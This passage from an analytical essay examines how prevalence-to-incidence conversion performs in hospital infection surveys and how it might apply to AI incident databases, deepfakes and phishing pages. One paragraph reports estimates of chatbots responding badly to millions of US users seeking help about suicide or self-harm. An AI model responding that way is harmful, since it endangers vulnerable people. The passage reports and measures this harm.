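Follow-up can remove the bias if the team weights each open case by one over its full length. In the example, the 2 short infections have a weight of 1/2 each and the 18 long ones 1/18 each, so each group has a total weight of 1 and the corrected mean is 20/(1 + 1) = 10 days. The 2008 paper *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling* covers the harder situation in which follow-up ends before some patients have recovered. It proves that, in a steady state, P divided by a suitably corrected mean is the maximum likelihood estimate of the rate, which is the rate that makes the observed data most probable.

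The correction can be large. Doerken, Zingg and colleagues (2019), in *Incidence proportion of healthcare-associated infections from a nationwide Swiss point prevalence survey*, weighted each of 1,314 Geneva patients with follow-up data by the inverse of their length of stay. The mean duration of infection fell from 29 days to 13. The estimated share of patients who acquire an infection fell from 17.0 to 6.1 percent, partly because infected patients stay longer, which makes a survey more likely to include them.

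In *Estimating incidence and attributable length of stay of healthcare-associated infections*, Doerken, Metsini and colleagues (2021) followed a subsample of the 2017 Swiss survey, which covered 12,931 patients in 96 hospitals, and used it to fill in the missing follow-up for everyone else. Their weighted estimate was that 2.3 percent of patients acquire an infection during their stay. An earlier report on the same survey, *National point prevalence survey on healthcare-associated infections in acute care hospitals, Switzerland*, gives an estimate of 4.5 percent. Part of the gap arises because the lower figure excludes infections that patients already had at admission. Of the 765 infected patients, 547 had acquired their infection during the current stay. If the 4.5 percent covers all 765, the comparable figure is about 3.2 percent, which is still about 40 percent above the weighted estimate.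 In Italy, weighting reduced the estimated number of new infections in 2022 by about half, according to *Application of an updated methodology to estimate the burden of healthcare-associated infections*.

Survey teams can also estimate the mean duration, μ, without follow-up. In a steady state, the number of open infections on their first day equals the number of new infections per day, so first-day infections make up 1/μ of all open infections. In the example, 2 of the 20 open infections began on the latest day, which gives a mean of 20/2 = 10 days. *Application of a new methodology and R package reveals a high burden*, a study of German hospitals, estimates durations in this way. Dividing the number of open infections by this mean returns the number of first-day infections, so the method is a count of new infections on one day.

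A single day has few cases, so chance has a large effect. Willrich, Haller and colleagues (2019), in *From prevalence to incidence*, reduce this effect with a statistical method that also uses older infections. The method assumes only that the number of open cases falls with age, which must be true in a steady state. It compared well with the alternatives in their simulations. Suetens and colleagues applied it to the 2016–2017 survey as a check, and the European totals stayed close to the published ones, although a few countries' results changed.

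### Comparisons with direct counts

The conversion came close to the direct count in the eight hospitals that supplied the worked example. Gastmeier and colleagues carried out three one-day counts in surgical and intensive care units, covering 2,169 patients, of whom about 147 were infected. They also observed 2,882 discharged patients in an eight-week study. The conversion gave 4.7 infected patients per 100 admissions, compared with 4.3 from the direct count, which had a 95 percent range of 3.6 to 5.2.

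Pooling three counts from eight hospitals reduced chance variation. The durations came from the eight-week study, not the snapshot, so they had no length bias. But a hospital that has followed its patients to measure durations has already counted its new infections, so the study is a good check of the formula but a weaker check of what a hospital could learn from a one-day survey alone. The team could not convert the data for two of the eight hospitals and advises against using the conversion, despite the close agreement overall.

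The conversion was roughly 60 percent too high at a Turkish university hospital with 1,150 beds, although the published figures appear to match almost exactly. Ustun, Hosoglu and colleagues (2011) counted infections there every Wednesday in 2006 and also recorded new ones through daily visits. Their paper, *The accuracy and validity of a weekly point-prevalence survey*, reports a calculated incidence of 2.41 and an observed incidence of 2.42, both per 1,000 admissions. But the calculated figure is actually per hundred admissions, since 5.42 percent × 8/18 = 2.41 percent. The observed figure is 602 infections divided by 249,000, which the text calls admissions and a table of departments calls admission days. Dividing the 602 infections by the 40,100 patients gives about 1.5 per hundred, compared with the calculated 2.41.

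Vicentini, Ricchizzi and colleagues tested the long-term care version of the conversion in four Italian facilities (*Validation of the prevalence to incidence conversion method for healthcare associated infections*, 2024). On the survey days, 3 of 203 residents had an infection. In the same facilities, the team followed 147 residents for about a year and recorded 160 infections, or 3.53 per 1,000 patient-days (95 percent range 2.99 to 4.08).

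The three infected residents had been ill for a median of 9 days, which the European rule doubles to 18. The conversion then gives 0.86 infections per 1,000 patient-days, with a range of 0 to 2.68. Without the doubling, it gives 1.73. With 7 days, the median duration among the followed residents, it gives 2.22, with a range of 0 to 5.14.

The team describes the underestimation as "by 1/4" in one place and "one third" in another, but the estimate was about a quarter *of* the observed rate (0.86/3.53 = 0.24), or 76 percent too low. With the 7-day duration, it was still 37 percent too low. The team also concludes that the results support the European method, because the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The test is too imprecise to support the method, since the 95 percent range for the ratio runs from 0.03 to 2.03. The data are therefore compatible with an estimate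 97 percent too low and with one about twice the true rate.

Most of the shortfall comes from the duration. Using 18 days instead of 7 multiplies the estimate by 0.39, and the remaining factor of 0.63 comes from the low number of infected residents on the survey days. That low number could easily be due to chance. At the directly observed rate, 203 residents would acquire about 0.7 infections a day, and if these last 7 days on average, about five would be open at a time. A count of three or fewer would occur about one time in four, even if infections were independent.

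The infections were probably not independent. COVID-19 caused 63 of the 160 infections in the follow-up and none of the three in the snapshot. Outbreaks, like any clustering of cases, increase the chance error.

The Italian data also weakly show the pattern that length bias would produce. The survey detected none of the 28 infections that lasted less than 5 days, 2 of the 96 that lasted 5 to 10 days, and 1 of the 36 that lasted longer.

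A much larger test took place in the Netherlands, where hospitals follow surgical patients to record wound infections and also survey all inpatients twice a year. There was a proposal to save work by using the surveys to estimate new infections. Meijs, Ferreira and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of surgical site infections cannot be derived reliably from point prevalence*, compared the two methods in 58 hospitals, with 90,337 operations in the follow-up and 13,288 surgical patients in the surveys. Only 5 of 82 yearly hospital estimates fell within the 95 percent range of the direct count, and many of the estimates were below zero.

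A negative rate is possible because two-thirds of the wound infections appeared after the patient had gone home. If patients who develop an infection stay in hospital for 6 days and the infection appears on day 12, then LN − INT is −6 days. The formula assumes that infected patients remain in hospital, where a survey can count them. P leaves out patients who are ill at home, and the length of their hospital stay doesn't measure how long they are ill.

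Restricting the comparison to infections that began during the first hospital stay removes this problem, but only 29 of 70 estimates then fell within the range of the direct count. Length bias can't explain the other 41, since the durations came from follow-up, and small numbers are a likelier cause. The surveys found 517 infected patients, or about six for each yearly hospital estimate, and a count of six has a chance error of about 80 percent in either direction. In one hospital the conversion gave 32.7 percent when the observed figure was 0.5 percent. The test was also strict, because it compared each estimate with the uncertainty range of the direct count and ignored the survey's uncertainty. Still, a hospital that relied on its own surveys would have had a poor idea of its infection rate.

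When counts are small, a close match between the two methods is also weak evidence that the conversion works. Milenkovic and colleagues compared the conversion with direct counts in two departments of a Serbian university hospital in 2022. In surgical intensive care, the conversion gave 5.3 infections per 100 admissions and the direct count gave 5.54. They conclude that the conversion can safely replace continuous surveillance in such units. But only 2 of the 17 patients in the unit were infected on the survey day. With the same durations, one infected patient would have given 2.6 and three would have given 7.9, both outside the 95 percent range of the direct count (4.24 to 7.22).

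In orthopaedics, where 1 of 40 patients was infected, the conversion gave 2.6 per 100 admissions, more than ten times the 0.24 counted directly. At the directly counted rate, a ward of 40 would average about 0.1 infected patients, so nearly every survey would give either zero or a figure many times too high. The team adds that routine surveillance may have missed some infections, which would make the true error smaller. They also cite a five-year study of two French intensive care units in which the conversion gave 24.5 percent and direct surveillance gave 51.4 percent. A high infection rate alone therefore doesn't make the method accurate.

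Across these studies, the conversion was most convincing where researchers pooled well over a hundred open cases and measured durations separately. National and European totals easily include that many cases, which is a reason to trust them more than a figure for one ward. But pooling does not correct a wrong duration, because the same duration rule shifts every hospital's estimate in the same direction.

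### Which of these advantages AI incident records share

The formula suits hospital infections because they are short. When cases last a week or two, the rate has to stay constant for only a few months at most. Even if infections with a mean duration of 10 days were doubling every six months, the growth would bias the estimate by only about 4 percent, assuming exponentially distributed durations. Some AI harms may be just as short, such as scam pages that a hosting company removes within days. But a file on a serious incident can stay open for months or years, and the same growth would then cause a large error.

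Infection rates are also fairly stable from one year to the next, apart from outbreaks. Rates of AI harm are less likely to be stable, because AI use is still spreading.

A hospital's greatest advantage is its list of everyone who could be an open case. Surveyors go through the patients on a ward one by one, whether or not anyone has complained, and auditors can check their work, as they did for 12,228 patient charts in the 2016–2017 survey. Suetens and colleagues calculated from this sample that the surveyors had found only 69 percent of infected patients, and that one in five of the patients recorded as infected had no such infection. Correcting for both errors raised the estimated prevalence from 5.5 to 6.5 percent.

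A regulator can estimate how fast new files arrive from a full count of its open files. To estimate the rate of harms, it also needs to know how many victims never report. A register built from news stories or complaints has no list of unaffected and unreported people to re-examine, so its staff cannot measure the share of cases it misses, as the hospital auditors did. An AI company has a list of its users, so it could examine a random sample of accounts on one day, record when each open harm began, and follow the affected users until the harm ended. This would reproduce the hospital design, including the follow-up that most hospital surveys omit.

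Hospitals can also add follow-up with little extra work when another record already contains the end dates. *The burden of healthcare-associated infections in New Zealand public hospitals 2021* matched 5,353 surveyed patients to national records to find when each went home, and converted a prevalence of 6.31 percent into 4.74 infected patients per 100 admissions. Someone studying fake images could likewise return to each web address found in a snapshot and note when the image disappears. The durations would still need weights to correct for length bias. Averages over closed files alone would have a different bias, which matters for US investigations of automated driving.

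## The AI Incident Database: late reports and no closing dates

The main public records of AI harm, unlike hospital surveys, start from news coverage. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor began building in late 2018. McGregor (2026) recounts in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he modeled it on aviation, where investigators collect failures so that the whole industry can learn from them.

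Anyone can submit an article about an AI failure to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors review each submission. Under the database's editorial guide, they add reports about a known event to its existing record and create a new record for a new event. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, so some entries describe harm that nearly happened.

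*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026 and had received 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Even fewer people do much of this work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the database as of May 2024.

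Two other public databases record similar events. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on media coverage and public submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automatic monitor, which takes clusters of news articles about the same event and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news.

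Any count depends heavily on which database it uses. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Part of the OECD's larger number comes from counting the same incident more than once. Its software processes news in a rolling four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that it can count one incident as several when articles about it are published further apart.

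### Which dates the records contain

To count open cases, a researcher has to know which incidents are over. None of the three records has a known field for this.

| Record | Size | When the incident happened | End date or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | incident date | none in the core record |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) | full date | none among the categories that the OECD names |
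| AIAAIC | 905 incidents (May 2024) | occurrence date, often only a year | none |

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) lists the key fields of the AI Incident Database. Each incident has a date, a description, the alleged developers, deployers and harmed parties, and a list of reports. Each report has a publication date and a submission date. The categories the OECD names for its own monitor, such as sector, country, severity and type of harm, describe an event but don't track it until it ends.

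Other researchers have added labels to parts of the AI Incident Database. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, tried to record more detail about the dates and harms of each incident. By 2024 it had labeled 214 of more than 750 incidents, so its labels could not show how many cases were open in the whole database.

Adding an end date to each record would require editors to decide when an incident ended, which can be hard. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident would start when the algorithm entered the process, but that date is unclear. The end is just as hard to date, because the accusations left families with severe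 debts and many children went into foster care.

The scandal is also a single entry, although each family could count as a separate case. Disinformation campaigns raise the same difficulty, since one entry can cover many fake videos over several years. To compute P/μ, P and μ must refer to the same unit, because dividing a count of campaigns by the mean life of a video would give a meaningless rate.

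### Why the total is not a count of open cases

The 1,460 incidents are a cumulative total. An incident stays in the total after the harm ends, so it keeps growing even if new harms become rarer. Dividing it by a mean duration of two months would give 730 new incidents a month, and that estimate would rise every year just because the list gets longer.

Two dated totals are enough to calculate a rate. The database contained 657 incidents on 5 May 2024 and 962 on 10 March 2025, which is about 30 additions a month. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1,200 on 13 October 2025, or about 33 additions a month since March. The figure for mid-2026 implies a similar rate.

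This is the rate at which editors add records, including records of old events. It barely changed while weekly users of AI chatbots in the United States rose from about 34 million to 243 million, by Mengesha and colleagues' estimate. With so few regular contributors, the steady pace could reflect how many articles they have time to submit and review. The number of harms could have grown much faster.

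Counting an incident as open while it still draws news reports would measure press attention rather than how long the harm lasts. A car crash is over in seconds, but the trial may make news years later, and a family's debts can last long after the coverage ends. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per incident, which shows how unevenly the press follows incidents up.

The formula would still work on a count of incidents now in the news. Dividing that count by the mean time an incident stays in the news gives the rate at which incidents enter the news. This rate would not indicate when the harm began or how long it lasted.

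A count of open cases is not useful for very short harms. If 20 collisions a month last ten seconds each, the average number in progress is less than 0.0001. A researcher who wants the rate of such harms has to count them individually, which the incident dates in the database make possible. Start dates make the formula unnecessary for longer harms too, but late reports distort counts of new cases as well as counts of open ones.

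### Open cases that nobody has reported yet

Suppose that editors did record when each harm ended. A case that lasts D days and enters the record after R days would then appear as open only from day R to day D. On the timeline of bars that gave P = λμ, the delay cuts the first R days off each bar. If R is longer than D, nothing remains, because the harm is over before anyone records it. In a steady state, the average number of open cases on record is therefore

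λ × E[max(D − R, 0)].

If 2 new cases begin each day and their durations are exponentially distributed with an average of 60 days, an average of 120 cases are open at a time. If every report arrives 30 days after the case begins, 61 percent of cases are still open when they enter the record. Because durations are exponential, these cases last another 60 days on average, so the record contains about 0.61 × 2 × 60 = 73 open cases. Dividing by the average duration of 60 days gives an estimate of 1.2 new cases a day, which is 39 percent too low.

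The spread of durations and delays matters even in a steady state. Every column of the next table has a mean duration of 60 days.

| Reporting delay | Exponential durations | All exactly 60 days | Half 10 days, half 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% visible | 98% | 98% |
| 30 days | 61% | 50% | 67% |
| half at once, half after 60 days | 68% | 50% | 71% |
| 170 days | 6% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, a 30-day delay hides every 10-day case but leaves 67 percent of open cases visible, because long cases make up most of the open count. The formula also covers delays that depend on the harm. If victims discover a fraud only when the fraud is over, R is never shorter than D and no open case is visible.

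The table's shortest and longest delays come from measurements by Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor. They measured the time from the incident date to the report date for two groups of entries in the database. For 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles, the mean was 170 days. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) that appeared after 2021, the median was 1 day and the mean 17 days. These delays appear to end with the news report, so they would not include any time before someone submits the article.

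A researcher can avoid the mismatch by measuring both numbers from the report date. In the 30-day example, the 73 visible cases stay open for an average of 60 days after they are reported, so still-open cases enter the record at a rate of 73/60, or about 1.2 per day. If staff also open a file for each harm that ended before it was reported, and the researcher uses the mean time a file stays open, the estimate becomes the rate of all reports. That rate equals the rate of new harms in a steady state where every harm is eventually reported.

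When harms are growing, late reports reflect an earlier and lower rate. If the rate of a harm doubles every year and every report arrives after 170 days, the rate of reports today is 2^(−170/365) = 0.72 of the current rate of harm, or 28 percent too low. Dividing the number of open files by their mean life adds a second error, the growth error described for the constructed register.

The 28 percent figure comes from treating every delay as the same, which gives the largest possible error for a given mean. The actual vehicle delays varied widely. In the distribution that Abraham and colleagues fitted to them, half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, while a few take years. With those delays, the rate of reports for a harm that doubles yearly would be about 13 to 16 percent below the current rate of harm. The 13 percent figure excludes delays of more than five years, as the team did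 when it prepared the data.

### Nowcasting a recent month

Counting incidents by the date they happened avoids mixing old and new harms, but the counts for the latest months are too low because some incidents are still unreported. Nowcasting corrects for this by dividing a recent month's count by the share of its incidents expected to be on record by now, based on past experience.

Suppose the database contains 10 incidents from September at the end of that month. In earlier years, 40 percent of a month's incidents had been recorded by the end of the month, so the nowcast for September is 10/0.4 = 25 incidents. This estimate is uncertain because the count is small. If incidents are independent, its 95 percent range is about 12 to 46. By the end of October, the expected share might be 70 percent. If the count for September has risen to 17, the new nowcast is 24, with less uncertainty because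 more incidents are known.

The correction fails when delays change. If contributors start using automatic news alerts, 80 percent of September's incidents might be on record by the end of the month. Ten recorded incidents would then mean a true total of only 12 or 13, but the nowcast would still be 25. If a backlog lowered the share to 20 percent, the same 10 would mean 50 incidents, and the nowcast would be half the true number.

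Tracking how the count grows can reveal the mistake, but only afterwards. If delays are as expected, September's count should rise from 10 to about 17 or 18 during October. If it rises only to 11, reports are probably arriving sooner than they used to. The editors would have to store the date they added each incident, because the latest total alone doesn't show how the count grew.

Abraham and colleagues report that deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to appear in the records, as people discovered them in retrospect, while later ones usually appeared within days. Delays may have shortened less than this suggests, because recent incidents with long delays are still missing. A data set that ends in September 2025, for example, can include an incident from August 2025 only if someone reported it within weeks. Estimates of the delay have to allow for this, or the nowcast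 will be too low.

The team nowcast the latest four months of deepfake incidents, because 97.7 percent of the recorded incidents since 2021 had appeared within four months. It multiplied the count for the most recent month by as much as five. That factor is hard to reconcile with a median delay of one day. By the last day of a month, nearly all of its incidents are at least a day old, so at least about half should be on record and the factor should be no more than about two. The team used a six-month window for vehicle incidents and left delays that change over time to future work.

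### Harms that never reach the database

Nowcasting adds incidents that will be reported late, but not those that nobody will report. The 97.7 percent is a share of recorded incidents, not of all harms. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* says readers should regard the database as representative of "public incidents", meaning those notable enough for press coverage.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters. People have to notice the harm and recognise that an AI system was involved. Someone must record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. A contributor or a program then has to pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each of these six filters passed 70 percent of the harms that reached it, only 12 percent of all harms would enter the database. Raising a single filter from 70 to 90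 percent would increase entries by 29 percent, even if the number of harms stayed the same.

The filters favour sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. They tend to miss slow harms spread thinly over many people. This particularly affects a count of open cases, which should consist mostly of long-lasting harms. News selection works against length bias, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. The durations of incidents that journalists cover would also be a poor guide to those of all harms.

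Companies could fill some of the gaps, since they receive complaints and can see how their systems behave. McGregor says they don't share incidents mainly because of legal liability. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for any detailed internal account of how a product hurt someone. McGregor also thinks governments find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws than reports of harm that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

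If a constant share of harms reaches a database, the estimate is too low but still shows the correct trend. For example, if the database always recorded 12 percent of harms, its entries would double when harms doubled. But the share may change with press interest, and the only way to find out is to compare the database with a more complete count.

### A comparison with mandatory collision reports

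California provides such a count for autonomous vehicles. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles by a legal deadline, and must also report the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Late news coverage does not explain the mismatch. When the team shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

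The team also used simple rules, based on each month's count and recent trend, to assign the month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases from the database and the collision reports matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

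These results are strong evidence against using the database to track monthly changes in risk, but weaker evidence that it misses the underlying trend. The database had no incidents in 54 percent of the months. Those months fell into a phase that never occurred in the collision reports, so agreement could not have exceeded 46 percent.

Small counts also limit the correlation. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists covered a random 7 percent of them, the coverage would be representative. But the correlation between the monthly number of collisions and the number covered would be only about 0.4.

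The two records also cover different events. The 75 database entries include Tesla cars under human supervision, incidents outside California and a navigation app implicated in an incident during a wildfire. The collision reports include minor bumps. The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but its stated period is only 74, so the exact figures need rechecking.

The clearest divergence came in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian and the company suspended operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. The average level in the database was 0.37 standard deviations higher over the next six months than over the previous six. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a surge in coverage. But the rise was well within chance variation (p = 0.705), so it is safer to conclude that the database did not reflect the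 large fall in collisions.

Counting incidents by a different date can reverse a trend. When the team counted vehicle incidents by the date they happened, the number rose significantly between 2014 and 2025. It had declined when they counted by report date.

### Risk, use and attention

A rising number of entries can have three causes, because

entries per month = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms recorded.

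If use of a technology doubles, harm per unit of use falls by a third and the share of harms recorded rises by half, the number of entries doubles (2 × 2/3 × 1.5 = 2), even though the technology has become safer to use. Checking whether this has happened requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur.

For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues measured incidents against the miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. Companies reported 23.4 million miles, and the database contains 39 incidents from the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents barely changed, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years.

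The team takes this as a sign that the number of incidents is due to growth in driving, not worsening safety. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with a constant risk per mile. The rate is also unreliable because it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. If the share of incidents outside California changed, the rate could rise or fall without any change in safety.

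The same division can mislead when the numerator is an estimate from open cases. In the constructed register whose harms double every six months, there are 100 new cases a month, but P/μ gives 59. If the doubling comes entirely from growth in use, dividing 59 by this month's use makes the risk look 41 percent lower than it is, because most of the open cases began when fewer people were using the system. An estimate of past harms should be divided by the exposure in the same past months, weighted the same way.

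Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven. As a substitute, the team added up the stars that users had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software, halving each star's weight every two years. It used Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of attention. The data covered 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025.

After these adjustments, Abraham and colleagues found a jump in March 2022, and the level stayed higher for 43 months. The raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023. They link the jump to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but their list of tools dates Roop's viral spread to 2023. The higher level after early 2022 remained after several changes to the method, although the date of the jump moved to as early as September 2021.

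The adjusted level depends heavily on the denominator, as the last months of the data show. Between February and September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, yet the adjusted level was close to its long-run average because the index of GitHub stars had grown so much. The paper does not settle whether the risk had really fallen. Stars measure interest among GitHub users, so they miss people who make fake videos with phone apps.

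Correcting for attention by removing everything that moves with searches can also remove part of the harm. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches was associated with 88 percent more incidents, though this was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). More searches may lead journalists to report more deepfakes, but a real increase in deepfakes would also make people search for the word. Underline's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a summary of a talk on the OECD monitor, reports that incidents are increasing but remain a stable share of all AI-related events in the news. This suggests that incident counts are growing in step with coverage of AI, but the risk per use is still unknown.

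Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure harm separately from use in conversations with chatbots about self-harm. They estimated that US conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. If these estimates are right, harm grew while the risk per conversation fell by 44 percent. The estimates rest on rough assumptions, and the team's model gave a probability of only 59 percent that use was growing while risk per use fell.

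Counts from the databases would have suggested a much larger increase. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, and those in the OECD monitor from 8 to 77. After the team removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD entries, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Expert judgement and its limits

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no statistical procedure can recover the risk from news reports alone. They propose that panels of experts decide which phase a harm is in, using the database and their knowledge of the technology, much as public health officials declare the stages of an epidemic from incomplete data. Such panels are needed in practice because people already act on claims about a harm's phase. When a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the *Guardian* ran an article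 four days later whose headline described fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a study.

The authors illustrate the approach with autonomous vehicles. They removed the Tesla incidents, since a human was supervising those cars, and focused on California. They assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. From the remaining reports they identified Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's growing presence by June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They say these events reveal two of the most important shifts in the mandatory collision reports.

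The demonstration is encouraging but far from a test. The authors acted as the experts in the same paper that analyses the collision reports, and no independent panel made a judgement without seeing those reports. The dates match only loosely. The nearest shifts in the collision reports were in December 2021, six months before the Cruise incident, and August 2023, two months before the suspension. The assumption that cars do not become more dangerous also rules out one of the changes that monitoring should detect. The authors acknowledge that their reasoning finds changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

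The labels also depend on judgement. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes since March 2022 count as "endemic and mitigated", meaning that safeguards are containing a persistent harm. Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic unmitigated" for their main text because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk in a lasting way. Another panel could have kept the first label, and a regulator might then have seen less reason to act on the same 296 incidents.

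## Deepfake images and scam pages: removal times that vary and change

News databases record no end dates, but anyone with the address of an image or web page can check whether it is still online. For online material, an open case is a harmful item that is still online, such as a fake nude image or a scam page, and the case ends when someone removes it. P is the number of items online at the time of a scan, and μ is the mean time an item stays online.

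The best measurements of μ come from phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another company to steal passwords. Researchers have followed large numbers of these pages from the first report to removal. There is much less data on how long fake images stay up.

### How researchers find and time live items

For *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) took page addresses from PhishTank, where volunteers report and check suspected phishing pages. Their program visited each page twice an hour until it disappeared or changed, which gave the removal time to within about 30 minutes. If a page failed to load, the program kept trying for at least 48 hours in case the fault was temporary.

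The start time was less exact, because timing began when PhishTank learned of a page, not when the criminals put it up. P should therefore include only pages that someone has already reported, as with late reports to the AI Incident Database.

Many pages had disappeared before PhishTank's volunteers could confirm them. Moore and Clayton left these out because they could not tell a removed phishing page from a mistyped address. If μ is their mean, P/μ gives the rate of only those new pages that survive until the first check, so it is lower than the rate of all new pages.

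A list of reported pages also leaves out some of the longest-lasting ones. CircleID (2008) described later research by the same pair, which found that phishing sites stayed up about five days longer when the company hired to remove them didn't know about them. A scan of that company's list would miss these sites, so the estimates of both P and μ would be too low.

Deepfake images are harder to list than phishing pages. The news outlet Indicator points out that many deepfake nudes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages. Platforms can also prevent outsiders from scanning public posts. Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's work on such images.

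A daily scan misses many pages that last only a few hours, but P is still right on average. Timing only the pages the scan finds would overstate μ, because of the length bias that also affects hospital surveys.

### Two studies of phishing lifetimes

Moore and Clayton followed 1,695 ordinary phishing sites that volunteers reported over eight weeks in early 2007. The mean lifetime was 61.69 hours and the median 19.52 hours. Fifty-seven percent of the sites were gone within a day of the report, but one lasted over seventeen weeks.

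In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how long 286,237 phishing addresses stayed up, again checking every half hour, over a five-month period. They covered phishing of every kind, not only pages made with AI. The mean was 54.04 hours, 12 percent shorter than in 2007, and the median was 5.46 hours, 72 percent shorter. Hosts now seem to remove the typical page much faster, but a minority of pages still stay up for weeks.

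The two studies are not fully comparable. Lee and colleagues treated a page as removed after three failed visits in a row, or about 90 minutes, and 3.2 percent of the pages later came back. Moore and Clayton's program would not yet have counted most of those pages as removed.

The newer mean is also hard to reconcile with the number of visits reported in the same paper. A page that stays up for 54 hours should receive about 108 half-hourly visits, but Lee and colleagues report 2.74 million visits, an average of 9.6 per page. Perhaps the crawler often fell behind schedule, or the lifetimes and the visits cover different sets of pages. Results that depend on the 54-hour mean are therefore less certain than the sample size suggests.

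### Dividing by the median

Companies often quote the median removal time because it describes a typical case. Netcraft, which sells removal services, advertises a median of 33 minutes for phishing pages in *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?*. But the formula uses the mean, which differs greatly from the median for lifetimes like these.

Moore and Clayton's 1,695 sites amount to about 30 new ones a day. With a mean lifetime of 2.57 days, about 78 would be live at a time. Dividing 78 by the median lifetime of 0.81 days instead of the mean would give 96 new sites a day, more than three times the true rate. With the figures from Lee and colleagues, the same mistake gives an estimate almost ten times too high.

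The mean is so much larger because a few sites last a long time, and those sites also make up much of the live count. Moore and Clayton found that the lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve. In the fitted distribution, only 7 percent of sites last longer than a week, but they account for 51 percent of the sites live at any moment. Sites that disappear within a day make up 55 percent of new sites but only 9 percent of live ones. A scan therefore mostly finds sites that hosts have been slow to remove.

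Medians can also distort comparisons between types of scam. In the data from Lee and colleagues, pages imitating the US Postal Service had a median lifetime of 1.76 hours, against 8.68 hours for pages imitating Facebook. If a scan found equal numbers of each, dividing by the medians would give a rate of new postal scams 4.9 times the rate for Facebook scams. Dividing by the mean lifetimes, 44 and 57 hours, gives the correct factor of 1.3.

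Skewed lifetimes also lengthen the lag, which is the average age of the cases used to compute P/μ and was E[D²]/(2μ) in the constructed register. Lee and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.81 days, which gives a lag of 6.3 days even though the mean lifetime is only 2.3 days. For the 2007 sites, the lognormal fit gives a lag of 10.7 days. Excluding the lifetimes of more than seventeen weeks that the fit predicts lowers this to about 7 days, so the estimate depends heavily on a few extreme cases.

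| | Moore and Clayton | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pages followed | 1,695 | 286,237 |
| Mean lifetime | 61.7 hours | 54.0 hours |
| Median lifetime | 19.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Estimate if divided by the median | 3.2 times too high | 9.9 times too high |
| Lag | 7 to 11 days | 6 days |

Even an 11-day lag has little effect when harms take months to double. If new phishing pages were doubling every six months, the estimate would be about 2 percent too low with a 6-day lag and 4 percent too low with an 11-day lag. For scam pages, a wrong value of μ could cause a much larger error than growth.

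### When hosts start removing items faster

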